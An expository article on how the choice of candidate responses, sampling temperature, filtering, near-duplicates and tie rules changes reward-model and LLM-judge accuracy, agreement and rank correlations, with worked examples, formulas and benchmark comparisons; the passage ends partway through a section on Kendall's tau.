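# How the Choice of Candidate Responses Affects Reward Model and Preference Evaluations

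## Candidate pools and the measures computed on them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that should reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models mainly for training and for selection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A judge serves much the same purpose as a reward model, but it is a general-purpose language model with a written instruction to rate a response or pick the better of two.

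The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) define a policy to include its decoding settings and stopping rule, so the same model run at two temperatures counts as two policies.

To test a reward model or judge, evaluators collect a set of responses, called the candidate pool, and check how well its scores match reference labels. These labels are verdicts that the evaluators treat as correct, and they come from people, an automatic checker or another model. Evaluators can't test every possible response, so they have to choose a pool, and the accuracy they report depends on both the reward model and that choice. Pool sensitivity is how much a score, ranking or conclusion changes when evaluators build the pool differently.

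### One prompt through an evaluation

Suppose a prompt asks for the final price of an 80 euro coat after a shop takes off 15 percent and then 10 percent of the reduced price. The correct answer is 61.20 euros. A policy generates four responses. Response A reaches 61.20 and shows each step. Response B gives 61.20 with no explanation. Response C adds the two discounts, takes off 25 percent and gets 60. Response D gives 55 without any working.

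An automatic checker and a human rater then label the responses. The checker marks A and B right and C and D wrong. The rater, who also cares about explanation, ranks all four in the order A, B, C, D. The evaluator then chooses which of the six possible pairs to compare and runs the reward models. The table gives invented scores for two of these models, P and Q.

| Response | Human rank | Checker | Score from P | Score from Q |
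|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | right | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | right | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 3 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D | 4 | wrong | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Most reward models learn to produce such scores from pairs. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, outline the usual recipe: copy a language model, give it a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it on triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores r₁ and r₂:

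Pr(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Training raises this probability for the chosen response in each pair by minimizing the probability's negative logarithm. P's scores imply that B beats A with probability 0.62 and A beats D with probability 0.96. Adding 10 to all four scores does not change either probability.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not affect comparisons within that prompt, but can change which responses remain when a developer filters a whole dataset by score. They subtracted a per-prompt baseline from the scores of six reward models. Every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, but the rated helpfulness of the responses selected across prompts fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Nearly all common measures compare responses only within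 a prompt, so they cannot detect this loss.

### The choices that build a pool

Before computing any scores, the evaluator chooses which policies generate the responses, how to sample from them, what instructions to give them, and how many responses to collect per prompt. The evaluator also decides which prompts and responses to discard, whether to keep duplicates, and which responses to compare.

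How much the responses differ in quality and style depends largely on which policies generate them. *RewardBench* often pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's. The later *RM-Bench* (2024) takes both the chosen and the rejected response from the same strong model, so a reward model cannot succeed just by favoring one model's style. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces the benchmark PPE. Its correctness half uses responses from four policies but compares only responses from the same policy. Training also affects how many different responses a policy can supply. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) counts two candidates as distinct when they differ on at least one component of the reward. On a question-answering task, the base model produced 4.04 distinct candidates per pool, compared with 1.33 after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement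 learning method.

Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word) is. The model assigns every possible token a raw score z, and the sampler picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is the temperature. A token that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1, about 150 times as likely at 0.2, and about twice as likely at 1.5. Higher temperatures make responses more varied, but they also make poor tokens more likely. *Before and After Temperature* (2026) found that a temperature of 1.5 moved about 13 percentage points of probability from tokens that the model had rated plausible to other tokens. Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens by keeping, at each step, only the smallest set whose combined probability reaches p. Some candidate pools mix temperatures. *Privacy-Preserving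 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) draws part of each pool at 0.2 and the rest at 0.8, with top-p at 0.9 throughout.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports that repeated sampling from one model often yields little variation. It instead instructs the model to write, for example, one response for each level of a five-point sycophancy scale. This ensures that the responses vary along the chosen dimension, even if the policy would never produce such responses without those instructions.

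A larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. If a policy answers correctly one time in five, four independent draws include a correct answer 59 percent of the time, and 32 draws almost always do. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a bad response that happens to score well. Frick and colleagues chose 32 responses partly to test for this.

Filtering then changes what the pool represents. Frick and colleagues discarded prompts on which the policy's responses were all correct or all incorrect, since no reward model can pick a better response there. With some exceptions, they also discarded prompts on which fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of responses were correct. The remaining prompts are of middling difficulty for that policy, and filtering on another policy's responses would have left a different set.

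Removing duplicates determines how much weight one answer carries. Exact copies are easy to find, and in the scheme of Zhang and colleagues they share one score. Identifying near-duplicates is harder because someone has to judge which differences do not affect quality.

The last choice is how to pair the responses. An evaluator can use all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, one fixed pair per prompt, or a sample of the pairs. For the pairwise version of PPE, Frick and colleagues sampled five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

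### Pairwise accuracy and the pairs behind it

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model orders as the reference labels do. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for a prompt x and a distribution D over unordered pairs of responses:

acc(r; x, D) = E over {y, y′} ~ D of 1[ sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(g(x, y) − g(x, y′)) ]

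Here r is the reward model and g is the true reward, which the reference labels stand in for. The bracket equals 1 when the two signs match and 0 otherwise, and E averages over pairs drawn from D. For a set of prompts, accuracy is the mean over the set. Accuracy is a function of both r and D, so a reward model's accuracy is defined only for a specified distribution of pairs.

In the coat example, P puts B above A and Q puts C above B, but each otherwise agrees with the human ranking.

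| Pairs in the evaluation | Accuracy of P | Accuracy of Q |
|---|---|---|
| All six pairs | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Each right response against each wrong one | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| A against each of the others | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| A against D | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| All pairs after adding a copy of A, leaving out the pair of copies | 7/9 | 8/9 |

Every row uses the same responses and scores, except for the copy in the last row. Whether P leads, Q leads, or they tie depends on which pairs are compared. Even with ten thousand prompts just like this one, each row would settle at its own value, so the differences between rows are not sampling noise.

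Razin and colleagues report a real case of the same reversal. They trained one reward model only on on-policy pairs, whose responses came from the language model they were about to train, and another only on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with responses from other models. A separate reward model supplied the reference labels for both. On on-policy pairs, the model trained on-policy had an accuracy of 0.660 and the one trained on UltraFeedback had 0.587. On UltraFeedback pairs, their accuracies were 0.630 and 0.762. Unsurprisingly, each model was more accurate on the kind of response it had trained on, but an evaluator with only one of the two pools would have concluded that one model was clearly better. Collecting more UltraFeedback pairs would make the 0.762 estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.587, the same model's accuracy on on-policy pairs.

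The standard error of a measured accuracy also depends on the pool. For m independent pairs and an accuracy of p, it is √(p(1 − p)/m). With 1,000 pairs, that is 1.4 percentage points at an accuracy of 0.70 and 0.7 points at 0.95, so a pool of easy pairs gives both a higher accuracy and a narrower confidence interval. Pairs from the same prompt share responses and are not independent, so the formula understates the error for a pool with many pairs per prompt. Resampling whole prompts, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do for most of their intervals, avoids this problem.

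Evaluations also need a rule for ties. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives half credit when a reward model scores both responses equally. Frick and colleagues exclude pairs that the voter called a tie from PPE's human votes, which removes some of the closest comparisons from D.

### Agreement, rank correlation and best-of-n

Inter-model agreement is the share of pairs that two reward models order the same way, right or wrong. P and Q agree on four of the six pairs, although each is right on five. Two models that make the same mistakes would agree on every pair. Two judges who guess will agree about half the time, so some papers also report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that two judges agreed on 76 percent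 of 29 response pairs, a kappa of 0.51.

Rank correlations compare whole orderings and run from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's rho, when there are no ties, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. P swaps the human rater's first and second places, and Q swaps the second and third, so for each of them Σd² is 2 and rho is 0.8. Between P and Q, Σd² is 6 and rho is 0.4. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, for each model against the human, and 0.33 between the two models. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy over all pairs, minus one, so whatever changes that accuracy also changes tau.

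The meaning of a rank correlation depends on what is ranked. *Before and After Temperature* ranks three responses per prompt, one per temperature, and averages Spearman's rho over prompts. With three items and no ties, rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 on any one prompt. Frick and colleagues instead use 16,038 human votes to rank 20 language models and compare that ranking with the one a reward model or judge produces. A GPT-4o judge matched 67.7 percent of these votes, but its ranking of the models had a rho of 0.96 with the human ranking, because errors on single votes largely cancel when each model has hundreds of votes.

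Best-of-n accuracy is the share of draws of n responses in which the highest-scoring response is also the best by the reference labels. For n = 2 it equals pairwise accuracy over all pairs, so P and Q both score 5/6. For n = 3 there are four possible draws, and P selects the best response in two of them and Q in three. For n = 4, P wrongly selects B and Q correctly selects A. A related measure is the expected true quality of the selected response, which Frick and colleagues plot for every n up to 32. If the checker defines quality, P's choice of B at n = 4 is as good as Q's choice of A.

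### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Much of the evidence on pool choice involves two benchmarks led by the Allen Institute for AI. One of them, RewardBench, pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model is correct if it scores the chosen response higher, so random scoring gives 50 percent accuracy on average. Four core sections (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning) contain 2,985 pairs. A fifth section consists of older preference test sets and counts half as much as each of the others in the overall score.

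Lambert and colleagues paired responses with quality gaps of different sizes. One chat subset pairs responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Three others draw on MT Bench, a chat test with ratings up to 10. The easy subset pairs responses rated 10 with responses rated 1, the medium subset pairs 9 with 2 to 5, and the hard subset pairs 7 or 8 with 5 or 6. Measured accuracy changes with the size of the gap, so the overall score averages over several quite different distributions of pairs.

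*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains, with completions from 20 models or from human writers. In five domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the correct response must score highest, so random scoring earns 25 percent. The rules for building the pool differ by domain. For math, the team drew five completions per model at temperature 1.0. For precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from one model, because mixing models would put a poor response that obeys the constraint beside a good one that ignores it, with no clear winner. Some of the factuality responses come from models told to make subtle errors, and the team dropped about 30 percent of the items because two AI judges disagreed on them.

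The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 prompts that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as each of the 495 prompts in Focus, the largest domain.

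Judges can either choose the best of four responses or rate each from 1 to 10, and Malik and colleagues report whichever method works better. When the correct response ties for the top rating, the judge gets half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. These ties make up about 2 percent of the item-level results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* dataset.

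Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The format alone could explain part of the drop, because RewardBench 2 usually compares the correct response with three incorrect ones instead of one. A reward model that scores the correct response above each incorrect one 90 percent of the time will score it above all three between 70 and 90 percent of the time, depending on how often its errors coincide. Harder and previously unused prompts probably account for much of the rest. A high score on either benchmark does not guarantee good results when the reward model is used to train a policy.

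### Generator temperature and judge temperature

In studies of pool choice, "temperature" means the generator's sampling temperature, which affects which responses end up in the candidate pool. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, compares judges with human raters on GPT-2 responses from three decoding settings. The judge's temperature affects how much its verdicts vary on existing responses, but it doesn't change the pool. An ordinary reward model has no sampling temperature because it outputs a number directly.

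Judge temperature adds noise that should be distinguished from pool effects. Earlier test-retest studies summarized in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. Yagubyan held the responses fixed and ran two judges 50 times on each pair at temperature 1. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

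The size of this noise also depends on the pool. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, whose two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and notes that verdicts may be steadier where quality differs more. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the judge scored each of 30 responses five times, with the responses drawn from three widely separated levels of sycophancy. Raising its temperature from 0 to 1 increased the typical standard deviation of its scores from 0.07 to 1.01, while the Spearman correlation between its average scores and the true levels stayed near 0.88.

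## How the spread and mix of response quality changes agreement and rank correlation

Reward models make most of their mistakes on pairs of responses that are close in quality. The same reward model therefore has lower accuracy on a pool with more close pairs. A simple statistical model shows how large this effect can be and when it can change which of two reward models has the higher accuracy.

### Accuracy when a score is quality plus noise

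Suppose a reward model's score for a response equals the response's true quality plus a random error. Quality is normally distributed across the pool, with standard deviation a (the quality spread). The errors are normally distributed with standard deviation b (the noise spread) and are independent of quality and of each other.

For any pair of responses, the difference in quality and the difference in error are both normal with mean zero, and their standard deviations are a√2 and b√2. Divide each difference by its standard deviation and plot the pair as a point, with quality on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis. All directions from the origin are equally likely. If we always subtract the worse response from the better one, the point lies in the right half of the plane, which spans an angle of π. The reward model orders the pair correctly unless the error difference is negative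 and outweighs the quality difference. The correct directions run from arctan(a/b) below the horizontal axis to straight up, an angle of π/2 + arctan(a/b). Dividing by π gives

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(a/b)/π

Only the ratio of the two spreads matters. The table also gives the matching correlations, with Spearman's rho for a large pool.

| Quality spread ÷ noise spread | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Pearson correlation |
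|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.2% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 64.8% | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The three rows can describe one reward model on three pools, with the noise spread fixed at 1 and the quality spread falling from 2 to 0.5. The model's accuracy drops by 20 points although its errors are no larger. In a pool of near-duplicates, the quality spread is almost zero, so accuracy approaches 50 percent. Ordinary pools may already be fairly narrow. Synthetic experiments in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) suggest that two randomly chosen responses to the same prompt behave much like a pair chosen to be similar.

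The formula averages over quality gaps of every size. For a single gap d, accuracy is Φ(d/(b√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With b = 1, accuracy is 64 percent for a gap of 0.5, 76 percent for a gap of 1 and 92 percent for a gap of 2. A narrower pool has a larger share of small gaps, which lowers its average accuracy.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, start from the same assumptions. They write accuracy as an integral, which they call "too complex to be solved analytically" and compute numerically. The arctangent formula is the closed form of that integral. They also derive that a policy's true quality rises by a²/(a² + b²) for each point of reward model score it gains. This is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three rows of the table, so in the narrowest pool only a fifth of any gain in score is a gain in quality.

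Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, study reward models that choose which machine-learning program to run. They use a formula that Sheppard published in 1899 to prove an equivalent result, that accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the Pearson correlation between score and quality. They also show that the expected gain from best-of-n is ρ × a × eₙ, where a is the quality spread and eₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (1.42 for n = 8). With a noise spread of 1, best-of-8 gains 2.55, 1.01 and 0.32 units of quality in the three pools. Halving the quality spread cuts the gain by more than half because it also lowers ρ.

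As an illustration, Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with 61.5 percent accuracy would need 907 candidates to match the result that a judge with 79.4 percent accuracy gets from 8. They note that the two accuracies come from different test sets. A single judge would show the same two accuracies if the quality spread in one pool were 3.5 times that in the other, so comparing the judges requires testing both on the same pool.

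### Range restriction in psychometrics

Psychometricians call this effect range restriction. If a university admits only applicants with high exam scores, its students' exam scores will correlate weakly with their later grades because those scores are so alike. The exam may still have been good for choosing among all applicants. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it predicts how the admitted students later rank.

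Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, which is due to Thorndike. If r is the correlation in the restricted sample, and s and S are the restricted and unrestricted standard deviations of the variable used for selection, then

corrected correlation = (S/s) r / √(1 + r²(S²/s² − 1))

In the noise model, quality is the restricted variable. The pool with quality spread 0.5 has a correlation of 0.447. Doubling the spread in Thorndike's formula gives 0.707, exactly the correlation in the pool with spread 1. The correction assumes a linear relationship and equal scatter at every level, but Pfaffel and colleagues cite evidence that it usually helps even when those assumptions fail.

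Evaluators usually choose policies or sampling temperatures, which affect the spread of quality, rather than choosing responses directly by quality. Thorndike has another formula for this indirect range restriction, but it also requires the selection variable's correlations with both quality and score.

Finding the right standard deviations is harder. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe how researchers studying hiring tests spent decades wrongly applying large corrections from studies of job applicants to studies of existing employees, where range restriction is usually small. About 80 percent of the studies were of existing employees. After revising the corrections and adding newer data for some tests, Sackett and colleagues put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.31 instead of 0.51. Structured interviews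 had the highest validity, at 0.42. They advise against correcting without a sound estimate of the restriction.

That advice applies even more to reward models. Most preference labels only record which response is better, so they give no estimate of the quality spread. There is also no obvious unrestricted population. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* makes a similar complaint about hiring research, where the true reference group is everyone who applied for the job. For a reward model, the reference group could be the outputs of one policy or of twenty, depending on how the model is used. Measuring accuracy on the relevant pool is safer than correcting a number measured on a different pool.

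### Evidence from text metrics and judges

Machine translation researchers encountered range restriction well before reward models became common. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) examines how well automatic metrics agree with human ratings of translation systems. For English to Kazakh, the correlation for BLEU, a metric based on word overlap, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when outlier systems were removed. Restricting the range does not always lower a correlation. For most metrics on Gujarati to English, removing the outliers raised it, presumably because the metrics had scored those systems inaccurately. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) found similarly mixed results for summarization. Among only the best systems, correlations with human ratings shrank on two datasets, even turning negative, but rose for several metrics on another dataset.

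Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 as a judge to score four responses of fairly similar quality to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge agreed with the reference labels on 67.6 percent of pairs, excluding ties. Adding one deliberately bad response per prompt raised agreement to 88.2 percent and the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores from 0.47 to 0.82, even though the judge's ability to tell the four original responses apart had not changed.

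Ties made the increase larger because the measure excludes tied pairs. Only four of the ten possible pairs per prompt include the bad response, but the judge gave equal scores to about two-thirds of the pairs of similar responses. If hardly any pairs with the bad response tied, they made up about two-thirds of the remaining pairs. The judge got 98.2 percent of them right, and the weighted average across both groups is 88.0 percent, almost exactly what Landesberg measured.

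When the judge compared two responses directly instead of scoring each one, its accuracy was 66.3 percent on pairs with the smallest quality gaps and 94.1 percent on pairs with the largest. The noise model predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not show that the noise is normally distributed.

### When two reward models share an error

Agreement between reward models is less sensitive to quality spread than accuracy is, because reward models can make the same mistakes. Two of them might both favor long answers, for instance. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality, an error that both models share, and private noise. With spreads a, h and b for these three parts,

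accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(a/√(h² + b²))/π

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin((a² + h²)/(a² + h² + b²))/π

The table sets the shared error and the private noise at a spread of 1 and varies only the quality spread.

| Quality spread | Accuracy of each model | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 68.7% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 66.7% |

Reducing the quality spread from 1 to 0.5 lowers each model's accuracy by 8.8 points but lowers the models' agreement with each other by only 4.5 points, so an evaluator who measures only agreement would miss much of the loss in accuracy. At zero spread, neither response in a pair is better, yet the models still agree on two-thirds of pairs because they share a bias.

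Without the shared error, agreement is always lower than accuracy. At a quality spread of 1, the two models would each be right on 75 percent of pairs and agree on 66.7 percent. So if two equally accurate reward models agree more often than either is right, they probably share errors. Checking this requires reference labels, which people often hope agreement will replace.

### How a change of pool reverses a ranking

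The reward models so far have all tracked overall quality. In practice, one reward model may be good at identifying which language model, or policy, wrote a response, while another is better at distinguishing two responses from the same policy. We can treat quality as the sum of a coarse part, which differs between policies, and a fine part, which differs between responses from one policy and has a spread of 1. Reward model A responds only to the coarse part and reward model B only to the fine part, each with a noise spread of 0.5.

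In a mixed pool, each response comes from a different policy. The coarse spread measures how much those policies differ in average quality, so it is zero in a single-policy pool.

| Coarse spread | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (single policy) | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| 0.5 | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| 1 | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 63.1% |

With a coarse spread of 2, A leads by 20 points. A developer who chose A on that evidence and used it for best-of-n sampling from one policy would do no better than picking a response at random. B would have been the right choice for that task, although A would be better for choosing among policies.

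This example is extreme because each model's scores depend on only one part of quality. Reversals can also happen when both models' scores depend on both parts but with different weights, as long as each model has an advantage on one part.

Differences between prompts can also act as the coarse part. In Landesberg's data, 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts, because some prompts had better responses overall. The judge's correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 across all prompts but only 0.27 within prompts. In a pilot with responses from a single policy, the overall correlation was 0.70, yet using the judge for best-of-4 selection captured only 2.2 percent of the possible improvement over random choice. The pilot had 24 prompts, so that percentage is very uncertain.

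Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a reversal of this kind. They trained matched reward models on human ratings, with or without information about each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the averages correctly ordered 76.1 percent of pairs within a prompt, against 75.3 percent for the version with them. But when each version selected the top 30 percent of responses from all prompts together, the mean rating of the selected responses was 0.118 points lower for the version without the averages, on a scale from 0 to 4. The accuracy difference is small, but the difference in mean rating had the same sign for every random seed, and the pattern also appeared in a smaller model.

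### When the order cannot reverse

Changing the pool cannot reverse the expected order of two reward models if both track true quality, each is equally noisy on all responses, and they differ only in how noisy they are. When two responses differ in quality by d, a model whose noise has standard deviation b has accuracy Φ(d/(b√2)), which is higher when b is smaller. The less noisy model is therefore more accurate at every quality gap, and so on average over any pool.

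The size of the lead still depends on the pool. With noise spreads of 0.5 and 1, the two models score 85.2 and 75 percent when the quality spread is 1. They score 56.3 and 53.2 percent at a quality spread of 0.1, and 98.4 and 96.8 percent at 10, so the lead is small in both very hard and very easy pools. With 1,000 pairs, each accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance alone can put the noisier model ahead in a small test.

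Two reward models with different training data or base models are unlikely to meet this condition, because their errors probably differ in kind as well as size. The evaluator therefore can't assume that their ranking on one pool of responses will hold on another.

### Coverage distributions in reward distances

Formal distances compare reward functions mathematically, without a set of test pairs, but they also depend on a choice of data. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPIC, a distance for reinforcement learning that does not require training a policy. In this setting, a reward function assigns a number to each transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state.

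To compute EPIC, the evaluator first removes "potential shaping", meaning reward terms that change the reward values but never change which policy is best. The evaluator then correlates the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts the correlation ρ into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The coverage distribution corresponds to the candidate pool. For single responses to a prompt, removing shaping is roughly equivalent to subtracting each prompt's average score. By the same formula, the reward model in the first table would be 0.23, 0.38 or 0.53 from true quality, depending on the pool.

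Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They compared a reward function they had learned by regression with Mirage, a function they designed to produce misleading distances. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table gives distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000.

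| Source of the transitions | Learned by regression | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 35.8 | 17.0 |
| Expert policy | 33.7 | 0.05 |
| Mixture of both | 26.1 | 397 |

On transitions from either policy alone, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than the learned function does, because neither policy often visits the misleading spot. The mixture visits it more often, which reveals the flaw. Policies trained on Mirage earned an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.47 for the learned function. The choice of coverage mattered far less for the four reward functions that Gleave and colleagues had learned from data, which ranked in the same order under all three distributions.

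Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true return an agent loses by optimizing the wrong reward function. The guarantee holds only if the coverage distribution includes every transition that the resulting policies make, and it weakens if some of those transitions are rare in that distribution. They recommend covering plausible transitions broadly, without putting weight on impossible ones. DARD, a later distance from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), is also sensitive to coverage, but its relative values under any one coverage distribution still predicted how well trained policies did.

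### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that quality is normally distributed matters most when a pool contains outliers. In the narrow pool, with a quality spread of 0.5 and a noise spread of 1, lowering the quality of one response in ten by 5 units raises the standard deviation of quality from 0.5 to 1.58. The formula then predicts an accuracy of 82.0 percent, but the actual accuracy is 71.1 percent, because only 18 percent of pairs combine an outlier with an ordinary response and the rest are as hard as before. The outliers inflate the Pearson correlation much more than accuracy, raising it from 0.45 to 0.85.

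When a checker labels responses right or wrong, pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on the spread in quality that comes from the share of correct responses. Suppose that every correct response has quality 1, every wrong one has quality 0, and the noise spread is 0.5. A reward model then orders 92.1 percent of right–wrong pairs correctly whether half the responses are right or only a tenth. The correlation between score and correctness, however, is 0.71 when half are right and 0.51 when a tenth are. Pairwise accuracy still depends on how convincing the wrong responses are.

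Noise may also change with the pool. If a reward model makes larger errors on unusual responses, a pool with twice the quality spread could also have twice the noise spread, and accuracy would stay the same. In a single-policy pool, responses tend to share a style, so a reward model that scores the style too high or too low will make similar errors on both responses in a pair, and these errors partly cancel. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.75, the effective noise spread is half as large, which would fully offset a halving of the quality spread. Narrow pools are therefore not always harder, and an evaluator cannot predict from the formula alone how much accuracy will fall.

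Reference labels are also noisy. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that even a perfect metric cannot match noisy human ratings perfectly. In the normal model with a label noise spread of 0.5, a perfect reward model has a measured accuracy of 85.2 percent when the quality spread is 1 and 75 percent when it is 0.5. Some of the accuracy lost in a narrow pool is therefore due to labeler error rather than reward model error.

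Errors in the high-reward tail are the most serious problem for best-of-n and for training, because both select for high scores. Under the normal model, expected quality always rises with the score. Wen and colleagues saw it fall in some of their best-of-n experiments, and reward models with similar accuracy behaved differently under strong selection. The tail errors that cause this may barely lower average accuracy. Suppose 1 percent of all responses are bad but receive very high scores. These responses appear in only 2 percent of random pairs, but they appear in 28 percent of draws of 32 responses, and best-of-32 selects one of them nearly every time they do.

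## What near-duplicate responses do to scores, selection and learned rewards

Candidate pools usually mix near-duplicates with distinct responses. The near-duplicates dilute accuracy in evaluations and waste draws in best-of-n sampling. When developers train a reward model on the pool, near-duplicates can also change which response gets the highest reward, even with unlimited data.

### Duplicate pairs in pairwise accuracy

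Neither response in a near-duplicate pair is really better. If the reference labels name a winner anyway, a reward model will match them about half the time. Let d be the share of such pairs and p the accuracy on all the others. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − d)p + d/2

Suppose 30 percent of pairs are near-duplicates (d), on which a reward model is right half the time, and its accuracy on the other pairs is 80 percent (p). Its measured accuracy is then 71 percent. A second model with 75 percent accuracy on the other pairs would have a measured accuracy of 67.5 percent, so the first model's lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. If the two models' errors are independent, an evaluator needs about two and a half times as many pairs to detect the smaller lead with the same confidence.

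The share of near-duplicate pairs rises faster than the number of copies. If five of ten responses are near-copies of each other, 10 of the 45 possible pairs, or 22 percent, are near-duplicates. If seven are, the share is 47 percent.

Copies also give extra weight to the response they repeat. In the coat example, a copy of A put reward model Q ahead of P by 8/9 to 7/9, because P's mistake of ranking B above A counted twice. With a copy of C instead, Q's mistake of ranking C above B counts twice, and P leads by the same margin. These scores already exclude the pair formed by a response and its copy, so dropping such pairs does not solve the problem. The evaluator has to merge the copies before forming pairs.

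### Tie rules and Kendall's tau

Evaluators can avoid arbitrary labels by recording near-duplicates as ties, but they then need a rule for scoring ties. Suppose an evaluation has 100 pairs, 30 of them near-duplicates. A reward model and a judge each order 56 of the other 70 pairs correctly. The reward model gives fine-grained scores that never tie. The judge rates responses from 1 to 10 and gives both responses in every near-duplicate pair the same rating. Such ties are realistic, since Malik and colleagues found that judges often gave several of the four candidates for a prompt the same rating.

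| Treatment of near-duplicate pairs | Reward model | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labels name a winner, and tied scores earn half credit | 71% | 71% |
| Labels name a winner, and tied scores count as wrong | 71% | 56% |
| Labels name a winner, and the evaluator drops pairs with tied scores | 71% | 80% |
| Labels record a tie, and the evaluator drops the pair | 80% | 80% |
| Labels record a tie, and only tied scores count as right | 56% | 86% |

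The reward model and the judge are equally good at ordering distinct responses, but the judge's accuracy can be 15 points lower or 30 points higher than the reward model's, depending on which of the five rules for handling ties is used. Only two of the rules give them equal accuracy. One gives half credit for tied scores, and the other drops the pairs that the labels record as ties.

Kendall's tau has the same problem, because its variants treat ties differently. Let C be the number of pairs in the same order, D the number in opposite order, N the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second orderings.

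- tau-a = (C − D)/N
- tau-b = (C − D)/√((N − T₁)(N − T₂))
- Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a close relative = (C − D)/(C + D)

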